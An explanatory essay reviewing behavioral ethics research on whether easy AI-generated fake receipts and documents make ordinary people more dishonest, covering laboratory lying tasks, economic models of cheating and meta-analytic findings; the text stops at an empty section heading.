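# Does Effortless AI Fabrication Make Ordinary People More Dishonest? The Behavioral Ethics Evidence

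## Everyday dishonesty and what generative tools made easy

Everyday dishonesty is small, self-serving deception by ordinary people, such as padding an expense claim or handing in an essay that someone else wrote. Psychologists and economists have studied it for about two decades under the name of behavioral ethics, mostly by giving people a chance to earn a little more by lying and counting how many do. Generative AI, software that turns a typed request into finished text or images, can now produce the paperwork to back up a lie in about a minute. Whether more people lie as a result is an open question. Easier and cheaper forgery should increase cheating if trouble and expense kept many people honest, but it should change little if they held back mainly because they wanted to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

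### A receipt for a meal that never happened

A worker comes home from a business trip and wants $60 for a dinner she never ate. Her employer repays meals against receipts, so she needs a fake one. The security writer Bruce Schneier recalls in *Faking Receipts with AI* (2025) that decades ago this took special paper and a special printer, and that a British company advertised the service to people covering up affairs. Later, when shops computerized their receipts, forgers needed some artistic skill to make a fake look right, and a worker without that skill could pay someone who had it. Adweek's *This Exists*, an item from before the AI generators, describes a shop that would print 15 receipts to order for $15, so that someone who ate a cheap dinner at a pancake chain could claim an expensive steak.

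On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) advertised photographic realism and accurate lettering, and promised access to both free and paying users. Earlier generators could already make lifelike pictures, but the lettering mattered more for forgery because a receipt is mostly text. Four days later, according to Firstpost, the venture capitalist Deedy Das posted a ChatGPT-made receipt from a well-known San Francisco restaurant and said people could no longer rely on "real images" as proof. *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (Axios, 2025) describes a reporter's test on 1 April, by which time free users had the tool. The first attempt, a receipt for two coffees, was unconvincing and had a false address, but some further requests produced a more believable one. The researchers and security firms that Axios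 asked had not yet seen fraudsters use such pictures.

Since then the tools have improved and multiplied. According to the Connecticut Employment Law Blog (2026), the job takes about 30 seconds with free software and no technical skill. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, reviewed the image generators available on 1 October 2026 and found developers promoting legible multilingual text, step-by-step editing and cheaper, faster versions for bulk use. They also warn that public reporting cannot show how common misuse is. For essays and letters, the equivalent date is late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

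The effort barrier, meaning the skill, time or money needed to fabricate something, fell in March 2025. Professionals mention skill most. Emily Chee, who investigates fraud for the accounting firm BDO Canada, says in Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* (the initials stand for accounts payable and accounts receivable) that the difficulty of Photoshop used to keep people out and that nothing does now. Money was never much of an obstacle, since a fake receipt cost a dollar. Paid services survived the arrival of free generators. ThaiCERT's *Warning! Fake Receipt Services Fueling the Rise of Online Fraud* (2025) gives a price of €16.99 a month for one that was still trading in July 2025.

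The time saved may matter most for ordinary people. Someone who orders a fake receipt from a print shop has to find the shop, decide to cheat some days ahead and wait for the post, and can reconsider at each step. An image generator can produce a picture of a receipt within a minute, so a person can act on impulse the evening the expense claim is due.

In Accounting Today's *AI forgeries launch new phase in anti-fraud arms race*, Mason Wilder, research director of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, argues that most workers who considered inflating their expenses with fake receipts found it too much trouble, and that AI now "opens the door for lazier fraudsters." Wilder knows the cases that came to light, but workers who considered a fake and gave up leave no record, so his view of them is a professional's hunch. The dollar receipt counts against it, as does the old trick of submitting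 the same genuine receipt twice.

### Stating a falsehood and fabricating support for it

Text and image generators have made fabrication easier, where fabrication means making a false supporting document or piece of work. Merely stating something false, such as that dinner cost $60, was always effortless.

The distinction matters because employers, insurers and universities seldom accept a bare statement. Accounting Today's *Tackling fraud in the age of AI-generated receipts* points out that accounting has always relied on backup documents, and for expense claims that document is the receipt. A receipt works as evidence because it is harder for a dishonest claimant to get. Someone who ate at a restaurant gets one with the bill, while someone who didn't has to forge or buy one.

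Economists call this costly signaling, and it applies to more than receipts. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) uses it to explain why readers can learn something from a student essay or a job application. Such texts are harder to produce for people who lack the knowledge or the interest, and AI shrinks the difference. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, extends the point to courts, banks and newsrooms, where many routines date from a time when certain proofs were "costly to fabricate and therefore informative."

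Contract theorists had worked out a version of this long before AI. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, modeled two parties who share a risk when one of them can falsify the outcome at a cost. Under the best contract that gives that party no reason to falsify, the payment is flat over one range of outcomes and, over another, rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar that the outcome appears to be worth. The parties give up some insurance to remove the incentive to fake. It follows that the cheaper faking is, the less the payment can depend on the apparent outcome, and if faking is free, the payment cannot depend on it at all. In the insurance model of *Hardball and the soft touch*, the insurer can learn the true loss only by paying to verify it, and the policyholder can spend money to make verification more expensive.

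*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) compares applications on an online job platform before and after the arrival of large language models, the systems that power ChatGPT. Before, applicants who put in more effort sent employers stronger signals, and a proposal that took two minutes was clearly different from one that took 30 seconds. Among applicants who later used the platform's own AI writing tool, more effort went with weaker signals, though the average signal was stronger than before at every level of effort. A document can therefore lose its value as evidence even if the people who send it are as honest as they were.

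Employers can avoid the problem through third-party reporting, in which the checker gets information directly from someone other than the claimant. Many companies are piloting digital receipts that come straight from the merchant, according to *Expenses fraud* (2025), a guide from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales.

### Old cheats with new tools, or new cheats

UNODC, the United Nations office on drugs and crime, places fraudsters on a range from opportunistic individuals with moderate gains to organized criminals who go to great lengths for staggering ones. Everyday dishonesty lies at the opportunistic end. The worker who claims an invented dinner has a real job, acts for herself and wants a small sum. Gangs that build synthetic identities or impersonate executives on video calls have other motives and skills, and cheap tools probably affect them differently. Some individuals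 fall outside the group by scale alone, such as the Italian who, according to Accounting Today, faked 2,600 boarding passes to exploit Sicilian flight discounts. Small frauds can still be illegal. In Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, a trial attorney says that a fake receipt is good cause for dismissal and can bring civil or criminal consequences.

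*Law-abiding majority?* (Karstedt and Farrall, 2007) reports that 61% of 1,807 people aged 25 to 65 surveyed in England and Wales in 2002 admitted at least one offense from a list that included keeping excess change, paying cash to avoid tax and taking something from work. Karstedt and Farrall called such acts the "crimes of everyday life" and found that most of the people who committed them would reject the label of criminal. The high-level offenders came from the better-educated and better-paid part of the sample. Everyday dishonesty was therefore common well before generative AI, so a claim that AI makes people more dishonest has to show that dishonesty has increased.

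Generative tools could lead people who already cheat to switch methods, which is substitution, or they could lead honest people to start cheating and cheats to cheat more often, which is expansion. Either can raise the share of fakes made with AI, so telling them apart requires comparing the total number of fakes with all the receipts that employees submit. Suppose 20 employees at a firm of 1,000 each submit one fake receipt a year, all made from online templates. Two years later, an auditor finds that AI produced 70% of the year's fakes. If there are still 20 fakes, 14 come from AI and the staff is as honest as before. If there are 60, 42 come from AI and cheating has tripled. In 2026, Treasury News Network reported a shift from template fakes to AI fakes among those that the software firm AppZen detected, while fakes of every kind remained a very small percentage of receipts.

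Whether AI makes people more dishonest depends on whether it only gives existing cheaters a new method (substitution) or also leads more people to cheat (expansion). Under pure substitution, the honest majority has stayed honest, and the problem for employers is detection. Expansion would mean that some people had been honest because cheating was inconvenient.

Karstedt and Farrall's survey gives a rough idea of how many more people might cheat if it became easier, because they asked about willingness as well as conduct. Seven percent had padded an insurance claim, but 22% would consider it. Five percent had claimed a refund they knew they had no right to, and 10% would consider it. The figures were proportionally much closer for paying cash in hand to avoid tax, which requires no document, with 34% having done it and 46% inclined to. This pattern could mean that effort deters people, but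 it could also reflect opportunity, since chances to pay a builder in cash come up more often than burglaries or burst pipes. People who say they "would consider" something also haven't committed to doing it. Karstedt and Farrall nevertheless treated intentions as the better indicator, because conduct depends partly on opportunity.

### How researchers measure lying

Company files contain only the lies that someone caught. Experimenters get around this by creating situations where they know what honest answers would look like. *The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 analysis of 565 experiments by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, describes the four tasks that most of this research uses. It includes only anonymous experiments with real payments and no punishment for lying. In every task, people can lie simply by making a false statement, without fabricating anything to support it, so the tasks show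 how people behave when lying takes no effort.

In the coin-flip task, participants toss a coin in private and report the result. One side, say heads, wins a reward and the other wins nothing, so anyone who tosses tails can gain by lying. The experimenter cannot tell who lied, but can estimate how many did by comparing the group's reports with chance. Suppose 75 of 100 people report heads. A fair coin should give about 50 heads, so if nobody who tossed heads reported tails, about 25 of the 50 people who tossed tails lied. That share, 50% here, is the liar rate. It is an estimate because 100 tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. If 55 people had actually tossed heads, 20 of the other 45 would have lied, or 44%. If 45 had tossed heads, 30 of the other 55 would have lied, or 55%. Larger groups narrow this range.

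The die-roll task works the same way with more outcomes. The participant rolls a die in private and earns more for a higher number, for instance a dollar per point. Honest reports of a six-sided die average 3.5, so a group average of 4.2 indicates some lying. A shortage of low numbers does too. If 120 people roll, about 20 should report a 1, and if only 10 do, roughly half of those who rolled a 1 reported a higher number. Participants can also lie a little, by calling a 3 a 4, which they can't do with a coin.

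The matrix task tests whether people lie about their performance rather than their luck. Participants get a set of grids, each with 12 three-digit numbers such as 4.56, and look for the one pair in each grid that adds up to exactly 10.00. Most people don't have enough time to finish. They then count their own solutions and pay themselves, perhaps a dollar for each, so they can earn more by overcounting. In the usual design, the experimenter checks the answers of a second, randomly chosen group and treats the gap between the two groups' averages as cheating. Other versions use a hidden code to match each person's worksheet to their claim, which lets the experimenter detect overcounting by individuals. Some of the gap can come from honest mistakes, such as miscounting or believing a wrong solution is right.

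The sender-receiver game adds a victim. Only the sender knows how much each of two options would pay both players. The sender tells the receiver which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chooses for both. If the receiver follows a false message, the sender gains money at the receiver's expense. The experimenter sees every lie directly, but motives are harder to judge because some senders expect the receiver to distrust them and tell the truth in order to mislead.

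To compare the tasks, Gerlach and colleagues use the standardized report, the average overclaim as a percentage of the largest overclaim possible. If *m* is the average claim, *t* the average that honesty would give and *t*max the highest possible claim, then for any average at or above the honest one

standardized report = (*m* − *t*) / (*t*max − *t*).

A score of zero means full honesty, and 100% means everyone lied as much as possible. For the coin, the score equals the liar rate, so (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) gives 50%. For a die with an average of 4.2, the score is (4.2 − 3.5) / (6 − 3.5), or 28%. The die score combines how many people lied with how much they lied. An average of 4.2 could come from 28% of participants claiming a 6 whatever they rolled, or from 84% adding one point to any roll below 6.

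## What theories of dishonesty predict when faking gets easier

How much the effort of faking matters depends on what else keeps people honest, and theories differ on what that is. Economists long emphasized punishment, psychologists emphasized the wish to think well of oneself, and newer models add the wish to look honest to others. A single inequality can include all three as deterrents to cheating, alongside the effort of making the fake.

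### A cost-benefit rule for cheating

The standard cost-benefit account of lawbreaking comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968). The economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it also applies to a padded expense claim.

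Suppose an offense brings in *Y* dollars, the probability of conviction is *p*, and the punishment is as bad as losing *f* dollars. The expected utility is then

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*),

where *U* stands for how much the person values a given sum. For someone who values every dollar equally, this comes to *Y* − *pf*. A $60 claim with a 5% chance of a $400 loss is worth $60 − $20, or $40.

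Becker knew that people differ in their willingness to break the law, but he put that willingness into a catch-all variable together with legal income and other influences, and did not ask where it comes from. Later researchers did. If it gets a term of its own, and effort does too, a person cheats when

*b* − *e* − *pL* − *m* > 0.

Here *b* is the gain, *e* is the effort barrier in dollars, *p* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is the loss if caught. The moral cost, *m*, is the discomfort of lying, expressed as the gain a person would need before lying became worthwhile.

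The worker who wants $60 for a dinner she never ate might once have spent $30 in time and money on a fake receipt. With the same 5% chance of losing $400, an expected loss of $20, she would gain 60 − 30 − 20 = $10, so she would cheat only if her moral cost were below $10. If an image generator cuts the $30 to $1, she cheats if her moral cost is below $39. Easier faking therefore changes the behavior only of workers with moral costs between $10 and $39. A worker with a moral cost of $5 would have cheated anyway, though she now does it with less effort, and one with a moral cost of $200 stays honest.

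In the inequality, saving a dollar's worth of effort also has the same effect as gaining an extra dollar, so experiments that vary the reward for lying are indirect evidence of how effort affects lying.

### Why lying costs something

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely set out the theory of self-concept maintenance in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008). In this theory, people want the money but also want to see themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can while keeping that self-image. One way they keep it is by recategorizing a little cheating as something more innocent. Mazar and colleagues suggested that taking a 10-cent pencil from a friend is easier than taking 10 cents from the friend's wallet to buy one, because friends borrow pencils. People can also avoid thinking about their standards at the time. Mazar and colleagues reported that participants who had just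 tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not overclaim on the matrix task, but Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues found no such effect across 25 laboratories in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (2018).

If this theory is right, lying barely bothers people while the lie is small enough to explain away, but bothers them much more beyond that point. They therefore cheat a little rather than as much as they can, and more money doesn't tempt them much because a more lucrative lie is harder to excuse. In one of the 2008 experiments, participants overstated how many matrices they had solved when each paid 10 or 50 cents, but not when each paid $2.50 or $5.

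Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, explained such results differently. In their model, each person has a fixed moral cost of lying, which can range from zero to infinite, and also fears being exposed. This fear grows faster than the prize, so a larger prize can deter as many people as it tempts. To separate the fear of exposure from the moral cost, they ran two games with students in San Diego, with 75 people at each prize level.

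In the cheating game, participants rolled a die in private and won a prize if they reported a 5. If everyone were honest, about 16.7% would report a 5. The shares reporting a 5 were 25% for a $1 prize, 29% for $5, 33% for $20 and 23% for $50, which correspond to liar rates of about 10%, 15%, 20% and 8%. The differences between prizes were not statistically significant. In the mind game, participants thought of a number, then rolled, and won if they said the two matched, so nobody could prove they had lied. The liar rate was about 18% for $1, 36% for $5, 29% for $20 and 39% for $50, and the upward trend was statistically significant.

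Kajackaite and Gneezy argued that guilt should be the same in both games, so it cannot explain why the prize mattered in only one. They conceded that people may find it easier to persuade themselves that they had thought of the right number, but this self-deception doesn't explain why more people lied as the prize grew. Even in the mind game, at least half of the participants did not lie. Some of them might have lied for more than $50, and others perhaps not for any amount.

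This matters for easily faked receipts because reducing the effort doesn't increase the sum at stake. If people fear exposure more when the sum is larger, that can explain why larger prizes failed to attract more liars, but it gives no reason to expect that easier faking would also fail to. The mind game is therefore the better guide to the effect of easier faking, although a forged receipt stays in a company's files, unlike a number in someone's head.

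### Looking honest as well as being honest

People can fear being exposed as liars even when they don't fear punishment. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Many explanations fit that result, so they turned them into formal models and ran experiments for which the models made different predictions.

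In one experiment, participants drew a chip worth either £4 or £10 and reported which they had drawn. When 10% of the chips were worth £10, about 39% of those who drew £4 claimed the higher sum. When 60% of the chips were worth £10, about 67% did. A concern for reputation can explain the difference, because a claim to have drawn £10 looks less suspicious when many people draw it honestly. A fixed dislike of lying can't, since the lie is the same in both cases. In another experiment, participants overclaimed less when a computer made and recorded the draw, which let the researchers see the true number but not who had drawn it.

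Abeler and colleagues also tested whether people copy each other. They led one group to believe that 41% of earlier participants had claimed the top prize and another to believe that 62% had. The prize was then claimed by 55% of the first group and 49% of the second, so the belief that others lie did not encourage lying, though the experiment was too small to detect a difference of less than 15 percentage points. Only two of the models they considered fit the results of every test, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

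A simple version of the model shows how the two wishes work together. The die pays one unit of money per point, and any lie carries a fixed moral penalty equal to 3 units. Someone who rolls a 1 and claims a 6 gains 5 units, or 2 after the penalty, to weigh against the embarrassment of looking like a liar. That embarrassment depends on how much the person minds and on how many of the people who make the same claim are lying. In the model, about 37% of those who claim a 6 are lying, compared with about 15% of those who claim a 5. Among people who roll a 1, those who hardly mind looking like a liar claim a 6, those who mind somewhat more claim a 5, and the rest report their 1. The model's reports are close to those of real participants. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, likewise found that most liars claimed the maximum but some stopped short,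 and that more did so when the experimenter couldn't see the true outcome.

For expense claims, this implies that a liar will prefer to fake a receipt that many honest people also submit, such as one for a $60 dinner rather than a $900 one. It also implies that faking becomes less attractive as it spreads, because a higher share of fakes makes everyone who submits a dinner receipt look a little more suspect, including the people who did eat the dinner.

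### Who starts to cheat when a fake gets cheaper

In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 employees, nobody expects to get caught, so *pL* = 0. Of these employees, 700 would not cheat for any amount of money, 50 have no moral cost, and 250 have moral costs spread evenly from $0 to $500, or about one person for every $2.

A fake receipt worth $50 at first takes $30 of effort to make, for a gain of $20. All 50 people without a moral cost use one, as do the 10 whose moral cost is below $20, so 60 people cheat. When the effort falls to $1, the gain rises to $49. About 25 of the 250 people with a moral cost then find the fake worthwhile, which brings the total to about 75. The original 60 count as substitution if they switch to AI, and the other 15 or so count as expansion.

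If making a fake had originally taken $60 worth of effort, nobody would have made one worth $50, not even the people without scruples. If it then took only $1 worth, the number of cheats at the firm would rise from zero to about 75, and two-thirds of them would be people whom only the inconvenience had stopped.

The value of the claim matters in the same way, as the table shows for a fall in effort from $30 to $1.

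| Value of the fake | Cheats when effort costs $30 | Cheats when effort costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0 | about 60 |
| $50 | 60 | about 75 |
| $200 | 135 | about 150 |
| $600 | 300 | 300 |

Small claims change most because the effort of faking one, equivalent to $30, used to cancel the whole gain. At $200 the same 15 people start cheating, but they add only a ninth to the total. At $600 everyone who would cheat for money was already doing so. The prediction is that easy-to-use generators will mostly add fake claims for lunches, taxi rides and parking tickets, and leave the amount of large fraud about the same.

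Much of the result depends on two of the invented assumptions, one of which is the even spread of moral costs. If the same 250 people had costs between $0 and $50 instead, the number of cheats would go from 150 to about 295 for the $50 fake. The mind game offers a rough check. About a fifth of the students who could gain by lying refused to lie for $1 but apparently would have lied for $50, while only about one employee in 40 in the invented firm has a moral cost in that range. Students who misreport a number in their heads differ from employees who forge documents, but the comparison suggests that the even spread may understate the effect.

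The other assumption is that nobody fears getting caught. A worker who sees a 1% chance of losing a job she values at $20,000 faces an expected loss of $200. She won't fake a $50 receipt whether it takes $30 of effort or $1. If AI makes the fakes so good that she puts the chance at 0.2%, her expected loss falls by $160 to $40, while the effort she saves is worth only $29. In workplaces with real penalties, the quality of the fakes may therefore matter more than how easy they are to make.

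### How AI could change the moral cost itself

The worked example assumed that faking a document feels just as wrong when it takes less effort. But if a machine makes the document, the lie may feel less like one's own.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, showed that people readily use such an excuse, though they studied fairness rather than lying. In the basic game, as described in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), one person chooses either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. Most people choose the equal split. In another version, two people decide together, and the stranger gets the smaller amount only if both choose the selfish option. Each is then much more likely to choose it.

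Dana and colleagues also hid the stranger's payoff behind a button that anyone could click for free. Some participants left it hidden, and fair behavior declined. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed this in a double-blind experiment. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

A worker who forges a receipt in Photoshop has to choose the restaurant, the wine and the total, so she can hardly avoid knowing what she is doing. A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up her expenses and fill in any gaps has some wiggle room, because she can submit the result without checking which receipts are real. The software plays the same role as the second person in the game, or the button left unclicked.

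The psychologist Albert Bandura called a wider family of such maneuvers moral disengagement. In his theory, people with ordinary moral standards do harm without condemning themselves by justifying the act, giving it a milder name, comparing it with something worse, shifting or sharing the responsibility, playing down the damage, or blaming the victim. A worker might tell herself that she is only "recreating" a receipt, that executives waste far more, and that a large company won't notice $60. Customers of a print shop could already make most of these excuses. AI adds another party to hold responsible, one that does the whole job. This creates moral distance, the weakened sense of responsibility that comes from not doing the dishonest act oneself. Experimenters have since tested it by letting people delegate a dishonest report to an AI system.

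Having an excuse doesn't always make people cheat more, however. Kajackaite and Gneezy made some participants enter questionnaire data for 15 minutes without pay before the die game. They expected these people to feel mistreated and lie more, but the increase was not significant.

AI could also make cheating feel more wrong, because it makes forgery the easy way to cheat, and forgery may be harder to excuse than rounding up. Someone who rounds a 43-mile drive up to 50 can tell herself that she did not measure it exactly. Puntiroli, Kandul and colleagues (2023), in *Dishonest Behaviour in Ambiguous Tasks*, tested how this kind of vagueness affects cheating. Participants secretly picked one of five beads on a screen, then looked for a target bead and reported how far it was from their own. Shorter distances paid more, and honest answers would average 2.0. The average report was 1.65 when the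 target was obvious and 1.23 when similar-looking beads made it hard to identify. Reports therefore went from about 18% to 39% of the way from the honest average to the highest-paying answer. In a further experiment, participants who took more time to find the target reported more honestly, though people who take more care may be more honest to begin with.

A receipt for a dinner that never happened is unambiguously fake, whether a person or a chatbot made it. A worker who asks a chatbot for one may even have to state the lie in writing. Someone who comfortably rounds up her mileage could well refuse to do that, and if so, the difficulty of faking a receipt wasn't what had stopped her before.

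Changes in moral cost could easily matter more than the saved effort. In the invented firm, 60 people faked a $50 receipt before AI and about 75 did afterward. Halving everyone's moral cost would raise that number to about 99, while doubling it would lower the number to about 62, close to the original 60.

### What evidence would separate the theories

Most of these theories are consistent with some increase in cheating when faking gets easier, so an increase alone wouldn't show which is right. They differ more on who starts to cheat and on which claims. The table lists each theory's prediction and a finding that would count against it.

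| Theory | Prediction when faking gets cheaper | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit (Becker) | More fakes, above all for sums that were not worth the trouble before; a strong response to checks and penalties | Total fakes stay flat although the tools spread and workers expect little risk |
| Self-concept maintenance | Little extra forgery; people go on shading figures that they can excuse | Many people who had only rounded up, or never cheated, start to forge whole documents |
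| Lying cost plus reputation | A moderate rise among people with low moral costs, mostly in commonplace claims, slowing as receipts come under suspicion | Fakes rise as much for rare and conspicuous claims as for ordinary ones |
| Moral disengagement and wiggle room | The largest rise where the tool lets people stay vague or leave the dishonest step to it | People cheat equally whether they make the false report themselves or delegate it at the same cost |

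The cost-benefit theory is the hardest to refute with company data. If a firm sees no increase in faking, a defender of the theory can always answer that workers were afraid of dismissal, and nobody records how afraid they were. Laboratory tasks with no punishment rule out that explanation, but they also leave out the document a worker would fake.

Self-concept maintenance makes a riskier prediction, that easier faking will increase cheating only a little, because people limit their cheating to keep seeing themselves as honest. But under the theory, people can also recategorize a dishonest act as acceptable. If they come to see an AI-made receipt as a paperwork shortcut, they could forge in small amounts and still think of themselves as honest. The theory would then be consistent with a large increase, so testing it would require an independent measure of how people see the act.

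## How much people lie in the laboratory when lying takes no effort

In most laboratory tests of honesty, participants lie by writing down a different number or saying heads instead of tails, so the tests already measure dishonesty when lying takes no effort. The experimenters also punish nobody, which reduces the cost-benefit rule to *b* > *m*. The rule then predicts that people will lie whenever the prize is worth more to them than the moral cost, which here includes any worry about looking dishonest.

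The tests show how many people stay honest when lying takes no effort. Effort can't be what stops them from lying, so easier faking alone shouldn't make them cheat, at least for similar sums. Researchers would need a second group of participants, for whom lying was harder, to find out how many of the liars would have told the truth if it had taken more effort. The standard tasks don't include such a group.

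### A die roll worth up to five francs

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, introduced the die-roll task with students in Zurich who had just finished another experiment. The researchers offered them extra money for filling in a questionnaire, and each student rolled a die in private to determine the amount. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, then worth about 80 US cents each, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They also encouraged students to roll again afterward to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing did not reveal the first roll.

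If everyone had been honest, each amount would have come up about 17% of the time. Among the 389 students who took part for the first time, 35% claimed five francs, 27% claimed four and only 6.4% claimed nothing. Nobody gains by lying to get nothing, so the students who claimed nothing were presumably honest people who had rolled a 6. Since honest people roll a 6 one time in six, about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, of the students were honest. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would have claimed five francs whatever they rolled. Others lied but claimed less than the maximum, which explains why so many claimed four francs. The average claim works out at 3.52 francs, against 2.50 for honest reporting, a standardized report of about 41%.

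Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi then changed one feature at a time. They tripled the payments, gave the unclaimed money to another student, or had students return it in sealed envelopes so that nobody could link a claim to a person. None of these changes made a significant difference, but most groups had only about 80 students, too few to detect a small effect. In another version, 34 students chose an amount without rolling a die. Five took less than the full five francs, even though taking it all required no lie. Some students in the die game may therefore have held back out of modesty rather than honesty.

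Of the 111 students who took part at least twice, 52% claimed four or five francs the first time and 77% the second time, and the estimated share of honest students fell to 27%. The returning students had started out much like those who came only once, so the increase probably doesn't reflect who chose to return. Students who had already taken part also expected more people to claim five francs, guessing 48% of participants compared with newcomers' guess of 28%.

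This suggests that what someone does on their first chance to cheat may not predict what they do on the tenth. But Abeler and colleagues found no increase in lying in experiments where people made up to 60 reports in a row. One possible reason is that the Zurich students had time between sessions to notice that no one had faced consequences.

### The averages across 565 experiments

Gerlach and colleagues combined 130 published and unpublished articles that used one of the four standard tasks. The table gives their averages, excluding experiments that reminded participants of ethical rules or told them how others had behaved. The last column shows how the standardized report changes when they correct for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish striking results and leave out dull ones.

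| Task | Liar rate | Standardized report | Standardized report after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 51% | 51% | Higher |
| Die roll | 52% | 30% | Lower |
| Matrix task | 48% | 17% | Much lower |
| Coin flip | 30% | 31% | Almost unchanged |

In three of the tasks, about half of the people who could gain by lying did so, compared with fewer than a third in the coin flip. The figure for die rolls is an upper limit because it is based only on people who rolled the lowest-paying number. They had the most to gain by lying, and some of them would have told the truth after a better roll.

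Liars also exaggerated more in some tasks than in others. If every liar had claimed the maximum, the standardized report for die rolls would have been close to the liar rate of 52%, but it was 30%. For matrix tasks it was only 17%, although almost as many people lied. Gerlach and colleagues attribute this difference to large claims being less believable in the matrix task. Anyone can roll a 6, but in 91% of the matrix experiments no participant solved all the grids. People seem to exaggerate about as much as they plausibly can, which fits the theory that they want to look honest as well as be honest.

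The liar rate also varied by setting. It was 49% in laboratories, 41% online or by telephone, and 26% in field experiments, which researchers run in everyday surroundings. Part of this gap arises because field researchers relied heavily on the coin flip, a task in which fewer people lie. After adjusting for the task, the participants and other differences, Gerlach and colleagues still put the field rate 15 percentage points below the laboratory rate. The gap was clear for coin flips and sender-receiver games but not for the other two tasks. A worker filling in an expense form probably has more in common with the field participants than with students who came to a laboratory to earn money.

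Students made up 63% of the participants, and the median age was 24. The probability of lying fell by 0.28 percentage points with each year of age, so a 50-year-old was about 8 points less likely to lie than a 20-year-old. A single snapshot can't show whether people become more honest as they age or older generations were more honest to begin with. Among men, 42% lied, compared with 38% of women. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had a liar rate 11 points higher than students did. These workers take part in many studies, and some may know from experience that nobody checks a die roll.

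The analysis by Abeler and colleagues overlaps with this one but covers only tasks in which people report a private random outcome. The average standardized report was 23%, which means that in a typical task with a top prize of one dollar, participants took home about 62 cents on average, compared with 50 cents if everyone had been honest and a dollar if everyone had lied as much as possible. When people reported many coin tosses in a row, fewer than one in 20 claimed to have won every time.

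### How publication bias distorts the averages

If journals prefer striking results, small experiments will mostly be published when chance has made their results large, so small studies will report more extreme results than big ones. Gerlach and colleagues looked for this pattern and applied two standard corrections. One adds hypothetical missing experiments until the results spread evenly around the average. The other gives significant results less weight, on the assumption that they were more likely to be published.

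The corrections raised the standardized report in sender-receiver games, hardly changed it in coin flips, lowered it in die rolls and lowered it sharply in matrix tasks. They also reduced the liar rate for coin flips to below 30%. The published averages for the three tasks without an identifiable victim, which most resemble a padded expense claim, are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The matrix-task average is the most affected, and much of the evidence for self-concept maintenance comes from that task.

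Publication bias should do more damage to claims about what makes people lie than to estimates of how many lie, because experiments that find no difference between two conditions are hard to publish. For example, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023) reports seven studies for which the researchers registered their plans in advance and recruited 7,566 people in three countries. Earlier work had suggested that participants who felt committed to another person would lie more, and the researchers expected the same. The effect was only 0.04 standard deviations, far smaller than recent meta-analyses had implied, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

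### Larger rewards and the fear of exposure

In most experiments, a larger prize doesn't produce more liars, as it should if people lie whenever *b* > *m*. Across the studies that Abeler and colleagues collected, the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. An extra dollar changed the standardized report, on a scale where 1 is maximal lying, by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by +0.003 in comparisons between groups within a study. Gerlach and colleagues looked at 33 studies that randomly assigned people to a high or low reward, and found that larger rewards led to more lying only in sender-receiver games.

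Kajackaite and Gneezy doubted one reading of the evidence, that moral costs are either close to zero or enormous, with few people in between. When they asked a seminar audience of more than 100 people, all but one said they would lie if the benefit were large enough. Larger prizes attracted more liars in their mind game, where nobody could prove a lie, but not in their die game. They attributed the difference to fear of exposure, which seems to have reduced lying overall as well, since across all versions participants were about 15 percentage points more likely to claim the prize in the mind game than in the die game.

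Men claimed the prize more often than women in the die game, but not significantly more often in the mind game. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that the risk of getting caught deterred women more than men.

The experiments with larger prizes come mostly from one source. Kajackaite and Gneezy point out that the evidence that lying did not respond to a 500-fold increase in stakes rests largely on their own die game, which had groups of 75. The rising trend in the mind game comes from groups of the same size, but a second version of that game supports it. In this version, the participant and a stranger competed for the same prize, so a liar took the money from the other person. About 28% claimed the prize when it was $1, 29% at $5, and 49% at $20 or $50. Honest reports would have given about 17% each time.

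Kajackaite and Gneezy also describe an experiment by Gibson and colleagues in which participants played chief executives reporting their company's earnings. The false report always paid 1.5 francs, while the true one paid 0.3 to 1.5 francs. Lying rose from 18% to 79% as it became more profitable. The researchers told participants that the false report was legal, which may have removed much of the fear and some of the guilt.

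Together these results suggest that some people respond to money when they feel safe. These are the people who could start cheating if it took less effort. In the mind game, they made up about a fifth of those who could gain by lying, while about three-fifths told the truth even with $50 at stake.

### Different ways of being dishonest

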